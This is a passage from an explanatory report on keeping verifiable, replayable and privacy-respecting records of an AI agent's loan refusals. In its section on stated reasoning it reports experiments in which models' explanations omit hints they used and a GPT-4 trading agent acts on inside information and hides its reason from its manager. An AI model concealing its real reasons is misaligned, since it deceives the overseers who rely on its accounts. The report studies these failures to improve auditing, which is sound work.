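| Bindschaedler and colleagues | Public blockchain | 48 microseconds per event, against 20 for plain logging; 512 bytes per event, against 272 |
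| Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* | Any outside witness, not yet built | 142 microseconds per request, or 16 milliseconds if the system waits for the disk; 97 milliseconds to seal 100,000 records |
| Dai and colleagues | Timestamping service, plus a full log outside the harness | Outside log 1.08 times the size of the records it checks, or 2.78 times as the group stored it |

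The times are medians. These designs ran on different machines and did different work, so the table can't show what a blockchain adds. The best evidence comes from Bindschaedler and colleagues, who also ran their own system without the blockchain. The median time was about 49 microseconds either way. The slowest 1% of events, which occurred when the system closed a batch, took about 30 milliseconds with the blockchain and 4 without. They did not compare the blockchain with a timestamping service. *Responsible LLM Deployment for High-Stake Decisions by Decentralized Technologies and Human-AI Interactions* (2025) also lacks that comparison. It recorded a language model's loan decisions on two blockchains and found that the private one handled 7.56% more transactions than the public one.

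Fees differ far more than speed. With one checkpoint for every 100 events, Bindschaedler and colleagues projected fees of $6,885 per 100,000 events on Ethereum and $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. They measured the computing effort on a test network and assumed the prices. The fee depends on the number of checkpoints, so the hypothetical bank would pay about $165 a day on Ethereum, or 6 cents on the cheaper network, to lodge one every hour.

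The one real advantage of a blockchain is that two parties can both check the record without having agreed on a neutral third party. Bindschaedler and colleagues think a blockchain is justified mainly in that situation, and that a timestamping service or public log may be cheaper and simpler if the parties have already agreed on a third party. Brömme, who also proposes a blockchain, accepts that other services can provide similar evidence if users trust whoever runs them. With any of these methods, a lodged hash proves that certain data existed by a certain time and has not changed since, but not that the data was true or that the software captured everything. The order of entries on a blockchain may also differ from the order of events, because fees and network delays affect when each entry arrives.

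The bank in the constructed example also has a legal reason to choose the ordinary route. Under the EU's eIDAS regulation on electronic trust services, a qualified timestamp carries a legal presumption that its date is accurate and that the data has not changed. Only an officially supervised provider can issue one. Racioppi plans to use qualified timestamps for this reason. An entry on an ordinary public blockchain has no such status by itself, so the bank would have to explain to the judges how the technology works and why they should rely on it.

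## Re-running a past decision and recovering its reasons

Even if the hypothetical bank can prove that nobody has altered its file on application 48213, the applicant may suspect that the refusal was a fluke, or that the file leaves out the real reason. Re-running the decision can do a lot to settle the first suspicion. The second is harder to settle, because the reason stated by a model or a person is not always the one that produced the decision.

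### What a replay needs

To replay the refused loan, the bank needs everything in the left-hand column:

| What the bank must have kept | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The exact model version | A newer model approves the loan, which proves nothing about the old one |
| The full context of all 12 model calls | A reworded instruction changes the result |
| The documents as retrieved | The agent applies today's lending policy instead of edition 7 |
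| The tool results | The credit report includes a debt that the applicant took on later |
| The sampling settings | The software makes different random choices |
| The software and the type of hardware | Slightly different rounding tips a close decision |

*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports results identical to the last bit in tests that held constant the chip model, the software versions, the number format of the AI model's weights and the number of chips sharing the work.

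The software includes the agent's own program. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) describes a test program that filled in a default answer whenever it could not read the model's decision, and did not log that it had done so. If the bank's program defaulted to "refuse" in the same way, a formatting error would look like the model's decision to refuse.

An agent also calls tools, and Khatchadourian distinguishes two ways of handling those calls. In a live rerun, the agent queries the tools again, so a different outcome may come from the agent or from changed data. In a controlled replay, software answers the calls with stored results. The bank needs a controlled replay because the credit agency's file will have changed in 18 months. It also needs a rule for calls with no stored result. For example, if the agent requests a bank statement it didn't request originally, the bank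 could stop the run and record where it departed from the original.

### Why the same prompt can give different answers

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it scores every possible next token, and the software usually samples one, meaning it picks at random but favours high scores. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks less likely tokens, and at temperature zero it always takes the token with the highest score. At higher temperatures, reusing the same seed, the number that starts the series of random choices, can make sampling repeatable.

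Temperature zero should therefore give the same answer every time, but on ordinary servers it often doesn't. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, traced the main cause to rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can affect the total. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0 because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1.

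The order of addition depends on how busy the server is. Servers process requests from many customers in batches, and their software divides up each sum in whatever way is fastest for a batch of that size. It might add four numbers as (a + b) + (c + d) in a small batch and one after another in a large one. The totals then differ very slightly. If two tokens have almost equal scores, the model may pick a different one, and the rest of the text can change as a result.

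The lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

Such differences matter more when a model takes actions. In *BlockLock*, Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) found that changing the batch shape changed the tool call for two of 188 test queries. If each of the bank's 12 calls independently had the same risk, about 12% of applications would have at least one changed call, though many of those changes would not affect the decision.

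### What identical answers cost

Thinking Machines Lab fixed the problem by making the software add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, a property called batch invariance. This meant rewriting normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention, the three operations in which a model adds up long lists of numbers. All 1,000 answers then came out identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, a server that normally handled 1,000 requests in 26 seconds took 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 with an improved one.

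Twelve days later, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported that building the method into SGLang, a program for running models, caused an average slowdown of 34%. LMSYS also made sampling above temperature zero repeatable by giving each request its own seed. It still recommended the deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

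Other measurements were less favourable. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) showed that one request that needed a repeatable answer slowed every other request in its batch, and total output fell from 931 tokens a second to 415. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that batch invariance cut output by up to 74% on larger models.

Both groups then built methods with less overhead. LLM-42 generates text at full speed, recomputes short stretches in a fixed order, and goes back to the last matching token if it finds a difference. Requests that don't need repeatable answers skip the check. CoRun processes each prompt separately and then pads every batch to a constant size, which gave 15% to 324% more output than batch-invariant software. BlockLock, published in November 2026, fixes the shape of the calculation only for the requests that need it. It added less than 1% to response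 times in tests on models of up to 14 billion parameters.

Some developers report little overhead from their own systems. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese open-weight model, describes batch-invariant software with minimal overhead, and *EigenAI* (2026) reports an extra delay of about 1.8%.

Slowness is therefore a weaker objection to repeatable answers than it was in 2025, but the bank cannot add repeatability after the decision. If the model ran on an ordinary server when it produced the refusal, the rounding depended on which other requests arrived at that moment. Switching to a deterministic mode 18 months later would produce a repeatable answer, but it might differ from the original. Guarantees of repeatability also have limits. CoRun's, for example, does not cover a different type of chip or a new version of the software.

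### The decision repeats more often than the path

A replay can be useful even if the text differs, because the bank mainly wants to know whether the decision comes out the same. For *DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026), two models each worked through 100 synthetic compliance and data-quality cases three times in July 2026. The table shows the average share of runs that matched the most common result for their case:

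| What had to match | GPT-5.6 Terra | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Final decision | 95.1% | 94.2% |
| Names and order of the tools called | 69.4% | 66.9% |
| Tool calls with their inputs and results | 51.5% | 45.0% |

Three runs that all differ still score 33%, so the figures in the last row are closer to the minimum than they look. In one case, Claude Sonnet 5 called the same four tools in the same order and escalated the problem every time. But in the first run it worded one search differently and found no history, while the other two runs found an entry covering 50 earlier cases. If the bank compared only the decisions, it could miss that its agent had relied on different evidence.

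Agreement between runs also does not show that the record is complete. When Khatchadourian deleted the same calls from the record of each repeated run, the agreement scores stayed perfect.

A few replays can make an agent look more consistent than it is. If an agent makes one decision 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, three replays have a 73% chance of all agreeing, while eight have only a 43% chance.

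### When the provider retires the model

The bank can't re-run the decision if nobody can run the model any more. Providers regularly withdraw hosted models, and the version used to refuse the loan may be gone by month 18.

AI laboratories have promised less than a bank would need. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic committed to keeping the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. This makes a later replay possible in principle, but Anthropic did not promise to run an old model whenever a customer receives a complaint. OpenAI and Google publish shutdown dates for older models, but customers can't tell from these dates whether the weights will be kept, so the bank has to ask.

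If the bank runs an open-weight model on its own machines, it can keep a copy. It should also store a hash of the weights because, as Khatchadourian points out, a local model's name does not identify one fixed set of weights. An exact replay would also require the old software and the same type of chip, and keeping all of this usable for six years costs money.

A cheaper precaution is for the bank to re-run a sample of recent refusals many times before the shutdown date and store the results. The sample probably won't include application 48213, but the results would show how often that model version reached different decisions on the same borderline case.

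### Five elements that no reviewed study records together

Replaying a past decision depends on records, and research on AI trading agents shows that those records are rarely complete. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) proposes testing whether a reviewer can reconstruct a single decision from the records alone, including its inputs, the context the agent retrieved, its tool calls, its output and any human intervention.

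When they assessed the published studies, they counted a somewhat different set of five elements:

- time-stamped inputs
- the agent's reasoning
- a link between each order and the intention behind it
- the model version and configuration
- human intervention

No study recorded all five, and the most any study recorded was three. The assessment is provisional, and Ren and colleagues read only abstracts or summaries of some studies because they could not get more. It also covers research papers, many of which test whether an agent makes money, so it is not evidence of what records trading firms keep.

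Recording all five elements seems feasible. The NextFund project recorded inputs, reasoning and the link to each order. Another project, Authority-Inference Separation, also recorded the link, along with human approvals and the policy version. Together they cover all five elements, if the policy version counts as configuration.

The agent's reasoning was among the elements studies recorded most often, and replay on identical inputs was among the rarest. Ren and colleagues rank replay above reasoning as evidence. They treat reasoning as the agent's own account, which a reviewer should test against other records.

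### Why courts distrust reasons that arrive later

Under US administrative law, an agency can defend a decision in court only on the grounds it gave when it made the decision. In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), the Securities and Exchange Commission had refused to let a company's managers exchange shares they bought during a reorganisation on the same terms as other shareholders. The agency based its refusal on earlier court decisions. The Supreme Court found that those decisions did not support the refusal, and it would not let the agency's lawyers defend the order on other grounds. The agency reconsidered, reached the same result using its own reasoning, and won when the case returned to the Court in 1947.

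The Court applied the rule again in *DHS v. Regents of the University of California* (2020). The Department of Homeland Security had ended a programme that protected people from deportation if they had been brought to the US as children, and nine months later a new secretary added new reasons. The Court limited its review to "the grounds that the agency invoked when it took the action" (quoted in Brandes). The department could explain its original reasons more fully or make a new decision, but it could not add new reasons to the old one. According to the Court, the rule makes agencies accountable and spares the other side from arguing against reasons that keep changing.

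The rule binds US federal agencies and not a private bank in the EU, but its reasoning applies even more strongly to an AI model, which has no memory of the case. At month 18 the model has only the file, which already contains the outcome. It can produce a fluent justification for that outcome, and may produce a different justification if asked again.

The bank can also apply the distinction in *Regents*. If the record from the day of the decision gives rule 12 and the figure of 42%, the bank can later explain how it calculated that figure. If the bank finds a better ground for refusing, it should make and date a new decision, which the applicant can challenge separately.

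### Stated reasoning and what drove the output

A reason recorded when a decision is made can still be wrong. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, though some providers show customers only a summary. A bank might be tempted to file this text as the reason for a refusal.

Experiments have shown that a model's explanation can omit what influenced its answer. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave models worked examples in which the right answer was always option A. The models became more likely to choose A, but their explanations did not mention the pattern. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic hid hints to the answers in prompts. When the models used a hint, their reasoning mentioned it only 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1. Ren and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-4 acted as a trader under pressure and was given inside information.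 In most runs the model used the information, and it generally concealed its reason for the trade from its manager.

*Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (September 2026) reports the most relevant recent experiment for the refused loan. Language models decided whether patients qualified for clinical trials and gave reasons for turning patients away. The researchers then edited each patient's record so that the stated reasons no longer applied, and ran the model again. If those reasons had determined the refusal, the model should now have accepted the patient. The best system reversed 65% of its refusals and the worst 27%. Telling one system to list everything that would have to change raised its rate only from 49% to 58%.

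These rates probably make the explanations look somewhat worse than they were. A doctor who checked a sample of the edited records judged about 80% of the edits valid, so some refusals may have persisted because of a faulty edit. Others may have persisted because there was another reason for the refusal that the explanation left out. Such an explanation would be incomplete rather than false, but it would still mislead a patient who relied on it. The patient records were also synthetic, and the models, such as GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, were no longer the newest.

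The paper's system, VERDICT, avoids much of the problem by using a language model only to translate the trial's requirements and the patient's record into logical statements. A conventional program then derives the decision from those statements. The reasons therefore determine the decision by design, although the translation can still be wrong. Translation errors affected 10 of 363 decisions in one test. VERDICT's handling of missing information accounted for a larger share of its disagreements with the reference answers, 31 of 59.

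The bank could divide the loan decision in the same way. The model would read the documents, and ordinary software would check whether debt payments exceeded 40% of income. Nobody would then need the model to explain why 42% was too high. Reviewers would only have to check whether the model had read the payslip correctly and whether the software had treated the unconfirmed €200 allowance as the policy required.

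### Re-running the loan with one input changed

If the agent applies the rule itself, the bank can test a suspected reason by changing one input and running the application again. Suppose the bank still has the model version and all the stored material, and runs three versions of the file 100 times each. The counts are invented:

| File given to the agent | Refused | Approved |
|---|---|---|
| As it was on the day | 94 | 6 |
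| With an employer's letter confirming the allowance | 4 | 96 |
| With the applicant's address in another district | 93 | 7 |

The first row suggests that the refusal was not a fluke, though the applicant could fairly object that the same file would occasionally have succeeded. Adding the letter cuts refusals by 90 percentage points, far more than chance could explain, so the missing confirmation strongly affects this model version's decisions.

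The address makes a difference of one point. With 100 runs of each file, the margin of error is about seven points, so a large effect is unlikely but a small one is still possible. To detect slight discrimination by district, the bank would need far more runs or a comparison across many applicants.

The bank needs to run each version of the file many times. Two runs of the unchanged file would differ about 11% of the time, so someone who ran each version once could easily blame the address for random variation. The bank should also use a different seed for each run. With one fixed seed and deterministic software, it would get the same answer 100 times and learn nothing about how close the decision was.

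The counts show what the model version tends to do with this file, but they cannot prove what caused the original refusal. They can also obscure a real reason. If the application had also broken a second rule, adding the employer's letter would leave refusals near 94, and the allowance would look irrelevant even though it was enough to justify a refusal. A change to the address may also be incomplete if the credit report still shows the old one.

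Nor can the counts establish that a reason was lawful, or that credit officer 0417 would have confirmed the refusal again.

### Did the officer really review the case?

People can also be wrong about their own reasons. In an experiment Nisbett and Wilson reported in 1977, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none of them mentioned its position when explaining the choice. An officer's note is therefore better evidence of what the officer considered than of what determined the decision.

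Whether the officer considered anything has legal consequences. In *SCHUFA Holding* (C-634/21, 2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision under the GDPR if a lender draws strongly on the score. A bank whose officers confirm whatever the agent recommends may find it hard to argue that people make its decisions.

*Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* (Seck, 2026) distinguishes systems whose results a person can override from those that take no action until a person approves the result. Seck's system is the second kind and records the output of each step as it runs. In a test on 11 insurance appeals, it sent every case it got wrong to a person, while two conventional agents each made five or six errors that they did not send for review. Eleven cases is a very small sample, and stopping for approval helps only if the reviewer looks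 at the case.

Niu (2026) argues in *The Chancellor Trap* that approving a polished draft takes less effort than checking the documents behind it, so reviewers may gradually stop checking and sign-off can become a formality. Niu supports this with the history of Chinese imperial ministers, who gained power by controlling which papers reached the emperor. The paper also includes data from many countries, but they measure how often AI failures become public, not the quality of reviews. The explanation is plausible, and even if it is wrong, it would be useful to log what Niu suggests, which is the evidence the reviewer saw, what the system left out, the options on the screen, and what happened when a reviewer disagreed.

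For application 48213, the officers' software could record:

- which documents officer 0417 opened before confirming, and for how long
- whether the screen also let the officer approve the loan or ask for the employer's letter
- the officer's reason, typed before the letter went out
- how often this officer overrules the agent

A log entry showing that an officer confirmed a refusal after four seconds, without opening the payslip, would be strong evidence that the officer did not review the case. An opened payslip and a longer delay are weaker evidence of a review, because an officer can open a document without reading it. Workload helps to interpret these times, since an officer who confirms 400 refusals in an eight-hour day has an average of 72 seconds for each. A low rate of overruling could mean that the agent is accurate or that the officers are inattentive.

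The bank can tell those two explanations apart by planting errors. It could occasionally give officers a test file in which the agent's summary shows debt payments of €900 but the credit report shows €700. No customer would receive a letter. If an officer confirms 18 of 20 such files without noticing the error, that officer's other confirmations from the same period are poor evidence that the officer reviewed those files. For a sample of real cases, the bank could also hide the agent's recommendation until the officer has recorded a decision.

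These checks measure an officer's habits, so they can't settle whether the officer reviewed this particular refusal. The best evidence for a single case is a correct detail in the officer's note that appears in the documents but not in the agent's summary, because the officer could hardly have written it without reading the file.

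## Keeping records without exposing the people in them

The file that lets the hypothetical bank account for its decision on application 48213 also contains the applicant's salary, employer, existing debts and a credit report that may mention an old insolvency. It also shows which documents credit officer 0417 opened and for how long. The bank's agent produces 10,000 such files a day, and a thief, an opponent in court or a future owner of the bank could use them in ways no applicant expected. Data protection law therefore requires the bank to limit what it keeps, but the bank needs to keep enough of the file to answer a complaint at month 18.

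### What data protection law requires

The GDPR's principle of data minimisation limits personal data to what is necessary for a stated purpose, and its principle of storage limitation lets an organisation keep data in identifiable form only as long as that purpose requires. The bank therefore has to write down why it is keeping the payslip. Answering a challenge to this refusal can justify keeping it for years, but the possibility that it will be useful one day is not a sufficient reason. Engineers with a second copy in a debugging tool have no reason to keep it once they have fixed the fault.

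People can also ask an organisation to erase their data. The most relevant exceptions in Article 17 let the organisation keep data that EU or national law requires it to keep, and data it needs to establish, exercise or defend legal claims. An applicant who demands deletion three months after a refusal therefore usually can't make the bank destroy the file. But the exceptions cover only the data needed for those purposes, so they would not let the bank train its next model on the file.

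Under Article 18, an applicant who needs the data for a legal claim can require the bank to keep it, even if the bank no longer needs it. Few applicants are likely to know this, and the right is useless once the bank has deleted the data.

Data that the agent retrieved from elsewhere may have its own time limit. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held (C-26/22 and C-64/22) that a credit agency could not keep entries about discharged insolvencies for longer than the public register did, which in Germany was six months. The bank's copy of a credit report may therefore contain an entry that the agency has since had to delete. The ruling concerned the agency's database, not a lender's file, and the bank has a good reason to keep the copy because it shows what the agent read. But the bank should ensure that the copy is not used to decide later applications.

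Regulators have given little guidance on how long to keep these records. The French data protection authority, CNIL, recommended in 2021 that organisations generally keep logs of who viewed or changed personal data for six months to a year. Those logs are for detecting misuse, and that period is too short for decision records. An expert report that the European Data Protection Board published in 2025 treats stored prompts and outputs as a privacy risk of language models. Neither document specifies how long a lender should keep records of the model calls used in refusing a loan, so the lender has to justify its own period in writing.

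### The order to keep ChatGPT's logs

A company that is sued may have to keep data it promised to delete. The New York Times and other publishers, who are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, wanted ChatGPT's output logs as evidence. In January 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to order OpenAI to preserve all the logs, but asked whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users had asked it to delete. OpenAI did not say that it would. Wang's *Order* (2025), dated 13 May, then directed the company to preserve and segregate all output logs it would otherwise delete, even where a user had requested deletion or a privacy law required it.

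OpenAI normally removes deleted chats within 30 days. According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order covered ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, and most business use of OpenAI's programming interface, but not ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu.

The duty to keep new logs lasted about four and a half months. Maatman, Donoho and Ryan recount in *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* that in October the court approved an agreement ending it as of 26 September 2025. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already set aside, but the agreement excluded chats from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It also added a narrower preservation requirement for selected accounts.

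The publishers first asked for 1.4 billion of the chats, according to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, and the dispute narrowed to a sample of 20 million. OpenAI wanted to hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' works. In its formal objection, OpenAI (2025) cited the legal scholar Paul Ohm's work on how often anonymisation fails. But Judge Sidney Stein upheld an order to hand over the whole sample on 5 January 2026, as the National Law Review reported, and OpenAI complied.

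According to the law firm Pearl Cohen, Stein relied on three safeguards: the smaller sample, the removal of identifying information, and a protective order restricting who could see the chats. Stein also gave less weight to the users' privacy because they had voluntarily disclosed their conversations to OpenAI. That reasoning would fit loan applicants poorly, since they have to reveal their income to borrow from a bank.

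In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). Most of the people who wrote these chats have nothing to do with the lawsuit. They could still be recognised after the logs are de-identified, because people often describe their own jobs, families and illnesses.

### Character.AI's chats in bankruptcy

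An organisation can also lose control of its records by running out of money. Character.AI, whose users talk to AI characters, filed for bankruptcy in the United States on 12 October 2026. Its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) offered substantially all its assets for sale.

Attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia objected to Character.AI's bankruptcy sale. The sale covered more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them belonging to minors (Constantin, 2026, *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*). Some users had discussed self-harm or eating disorders with characters that posed as therapists. The company had said in its privacy policy that it did not sell personal information for money. In a test by consumer groups, a therapist character had promised that anything the user shared would stay between the two of them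 (Jones, 2026, *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*).

The contract signed in November offered users little protection. *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the contract required a court order allowing the chats to move "without requiring any further consent of any third parties". The seller's privacy assurances would expire when the sale closed, and the buyer made none for afterwards.

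The terms had improved by the end of the auction. On 2 December Character.AI named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the winning bidder, at over $32 million. In its announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company denies that the deal is a sale of data to a data buyer, because the new owner will keep the service running. Adults' chats will move with the platform, but the accounts and data of users under 18 will not, which does not necessarily mean that anybody will delete them. The court still has to approve the sale, at a hearing scheduled for 7 and 8 December.

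The states complained that the data for sale included risk scores that Character.AI had assigned to users it had flagged. A company may create such scores to protect people, but once they exist, a buyer can acquire them. Similarly, if another lender bought the hypothetical bank, it could acquire the bank's file on a refused applicant.

### Layers, pseudonyms and redaction

The bank can reduce these risks by splitting each file into layers, with different readers and different retention periods. For the refused loan, the split might look like this:

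| Layer | Contents | Who may open it | Kept for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision record | What the agent decided, under which rule and on what figures, with an application number instead of a name | Credit review desk | Six years |
| Evidence | Payslip, credit report and text of the 12 model calls, all encrypted | Two authorised people together, for a complaint or an audit | Six years |
| Review trail | What officer 0417 opened, and for how long | Complaints and audit staff, but not the officer's manager | Six years |
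| Debugging copies | Prompts and outputs in the engineers' tools | Engineers | 30 days |
| Access log | Who opened the other layers, when and why | Data protection officer | One year |

Shi and DiFranzo (2026) argue in *When Agents Act Unwatched* that a full trace may expose sensitive data, while a short summary may omit the evidence somebody needs to challenge a decision. They recommend separate views for different audiences, all tied to the same action identifier and source record.

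Keeping records in layers fails if the bank deletes the wrong layer too soon. If it had deleted the evidence after a year, the decision record would still show a net income of €2,500, but nobody could compare that figure with the payslip. Layering also fails if copies remain in emails, spreadsheets and backups that have no deletion schedule.

A faithful record has to contain what the model read, so it is safer to give the model less data than to trim the record afterwards. If a bank's AI agent never retrieves an applicant's marital status, the bank doesn't need to store it. Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, similarly argues in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* that chatbot companies would not collect so much data if they cared about privacy.

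Pseudonyms work best when software adds them before the first model call. It can replace the applicant's name with a number and keep the table that links the two in a separate system. The stored prompt then matches what the model received, and the bank can still replay the decision. But a colleague may be able to recognise the applicant from a salary, an employer and a district. The data also remains personal data under the GDPR for the bank, because it holds the table.

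Redaction can remove too little or too much. Software that looks for names and account numbers may miss a phrase such as "my husband, the mayor". If it masks every amount, nobody can check how the agent arrived at 42%. The News Plaintiffs (2026) complained in a July 2026 motion for sanctions that OpenAI had redacted the 20 million chats so heavily that they were "unusable". The bank should therefore redact only the copy it discloses and keep the original encrypted.

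The access log discourages staff from browsing files out of curiosity, but only if somebody reviews the log. It can't prevent disclosure through a court order or a sale, and an administrator who can copy the database directly may leave no entry.

### Records about staff

These logs also describe the bank's employees. In *Pankki S* (C-579/21, 2023), a customer of a Finnish bank, who also worked there, wanted to know which colleagues had looked at his data. The EU's Court of Justice held that he was entitled to the dates and purposes of the searches, but not to the employees' names unless he needed them to exercise his rights. Even then, the employees' rights had to be weighed against his. By the same reasoning, the refused applicant could probably learn when somebody reviewed the application, but not necessarily officer 0417's name.

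Monitoring may also make the records worse. In *Accountability Capture*, Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025) asked 100 people who build, manage or use algorithmic systems about record-keeping at work. Fifty-eight said record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of the 58 considered the changes positive. But 23 said employees had tried to resist or evade it. One described colleagues who altered large amounts of data to meet their performance targets and changed it back after the audit.

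The percentages are only a rough guide, because the group recruited its respondents through an online platform, most had five years' experience or less, and the figures cover all kinds of algorithmic systems. Still, if managers at the bank use the review trail to rank officers by speed, officers have an incentive to leave each payslip open for a minute without reading it, which would make the trail worthless as evidence of review.

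The bank should therefore keep the review trail out of performance ratings and tell officers so in advance. This separation may be hard to maintain, because organisations tend to reuse data they already have. In the survey, 74% of respondents said their organisations kept records to monitor or improve a system's performance, while only 18% considered reuse a concern. In Germany, the works council has a say before an employer introduces technology that can monitor staff, so the bank would have to negotiate these limits with the council.

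### Preservation when a dispute begins

A bank that deletes on schedule needs a way to stop. Maatman and colleagues advise companies to build "pause" controls that can suspend deletion for a particular user, region or product. For application 48213, the procedure could run as follows:

1. An employee in any department who receives a complaint or a lawyer's letter reports the application number.
2. Software suspends deletion of every layer of that file, along with edition 7 of the lending policy and anything the bank has stored for a replay.
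3. The bank asks its suppliers to preserve whatever they still hold about the case.
4. If the complaint suggests a general fault, the bank also preserves the files of other applicants whom the fault may have affected.
5. A named person reviews the hold every few months and lifts it when the dispute ends.

A hold protects only the records the bank still has, so it can't replace the six-year retention period. It may also start too late if a branch employee mistakes an angry phone call for ordinary dissatisfaction and doesn't report it.

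The fourth step can come to resemble the blanket order against OpenAI. If the suspected fault might have affected any refusal, the bank would have to hold the files of thousands of people who never complained. Limiting the hold to refusals that involved an unconfirmed allowance would protect most of them. Maatman and colleagues conclude from the OpenAI case that courts will consider such limits if a company can document them, and that a conflict with privacy law will not by itself excuse destroying evidence. Their advice rests on one American case, and a European court might give more weight to the privacy of people who never complained.

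### Zero retention at the model's provider

Under a zero-retention contract, a model provider does not store what the customer sends or what the model returns. OpenAI offers this to some business customers, and because it never stored their data, it had none to keep under the preservation order. Such a contract gives a bank that sends payslips to an outside provider strong protection if the provider has a breach, is sued or goes bankrupt.

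The cost is that the provider has no independent copy of the 12 model calls to compare with the bank's own log.

The bank would usually give up less than this suggests. Without the special contract, OpenAI removes inputs and outputs from its logs after 30 days unless the law requires it to keep them. By month 18, OpenAI's copy would have been gone for about 17 months. That copy would help only if the bank compared it with its own log in the first few weeks or arranged for longer storage.

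The bank would do better to choose zero retention and keep the full text of the calls itself. It could also ask the provider to sign a hash of each request and response before discarding them, similar to the receipts Figuera proposes for other services. The provider would then vouch for the text without holding it. A zero-retention contract is dangerous if the bank assumes somebody else is keeping the evidence, because then nobody has it.

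### Deleting an entry without breaking the chain

When the retention period ends, the bank has to delete the applicant's data from a log designed to reveal any deletion. It can do both if it keeps the data outside the hash chain from the start:

1. Software creates a random encryption key for the application and a random number, called a salt, for each entry.
2. It encrypts the entry's content and stores the encrypted text in an ordinary database.
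3. It joins the salt to the encrypted text, hashes the result, and writes only that hash into the chain.
4. It stores the key and the salt in a separate, protected system.

In symbols, with K as the key, r as the salt and m as the content:

c = Encrypt(K, m)

h = SHA-256(r ‖ c)

The chain contains h. During the six years, an auditor with access to c, r and K can recompute the hash, confirm that it matches the chain, and decrypt the entry. To delete the entry, the bank destroys K and r and erases c. The chain can still be verified because h has not changed, but h can no longer be matched to an entry.

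A plain hash of the content would not hide it. If the chain held an unsalted hash of the applicant's monthly income in whole euros, anyone could hash all 9,001 values from €1,000 to €10,000 in well under a second and see that €2,500 matches. Adding the monthly debt payments, from €0 to €2,000, raises the number of combinations to about 18 million, which an ordinary laptop can work through in a minute or less. A salt of 256 random bits makes guessing infeasible, but only if it stays secret. If the bank wrote the salt next to the hash, the attacker could include it in each guess.

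The salt is useful even though the text is encrypted. If the hash were unsalted, anyone who found an old backup of c could match it to its place and time in the chain.

The same technique helps with redaction. If the bank hashes each field separately, using a different salt for each, it can disclose the debt figure and prove it is authentic while withholding the employer's name.

Key destruction fails if a copy of the key survives in a backup, or if somebody exported the decrypted text. It also fails if the chain contains revealing details, so each entry should carry a random identifier instead of the number 48213 or the officer's number. The bank could also abuse key destruction by destroying the key to an embarrassing file and still presenting a chain that verifies. To prevent this, the bank should log each destruction with the date, the retention rule and the person who approved it, and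 the software should block the destruction of any key under a hold.

Lawyers can disagree about whether the remaining hash is personal data. It clearly is while the bank holds the key and the salt, because the bank can link it to the applicant. Once the bank destroys them, one can argue that the hash is anonymous, because the GDPR considers the means somebody is reasonably likely to use to identify a person, and no such means remain. The Court of Justice also held in *EDPS v SRB* (C-413/23 P, 2025) that pseudonymised data is not necessarily personal data for everyone who receives it.

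CNIL was more cautious in its 2018 guidance on blockchains. It accepted that destroying the key can make data practically inaccessible and said this comes close to the effects of erasure, but it did not equate the two. The argument for anonymity is stronger when the key, the salt, the encrypted text and every copy are gone and the entry contains nothing else about the person. Unless the bank can prove all of that, it should treat the hash as personal data.

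### Who should bear the risk of a lawful deletion?

If the bank deletes the evidence on schedule, before anyone has complained, and the applicant objects later, either the bank or the applicant has to bear the consequences of the missing evidence.

The argument for placing the risk on the bank is that it chose the retention period and the applicant could not. If deletion did not weaken the bank's position in court, the bank would have a reason to delete whatever might embarrass it as early as the law allowed. The GDPR's accountability principle supports the same approach for data protection, because it requires an organisation to be able to demonstrate that it complied. The publishers suing OpenAI want a strong version of this rule. They have asked the court to find that the logs would have shown substantial copying of their work, to bar OpenAI from arguing otherwise or relying on the 20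 million chats, and to tell the jury. However, they allege that OpenAI kept deleting logs after the lawsuit began and even after the preservation order, so their motion is not about innocent deletion. OpenAI's chronology of the case, which runs to the end of October 2026, lists no ruling on the motion.

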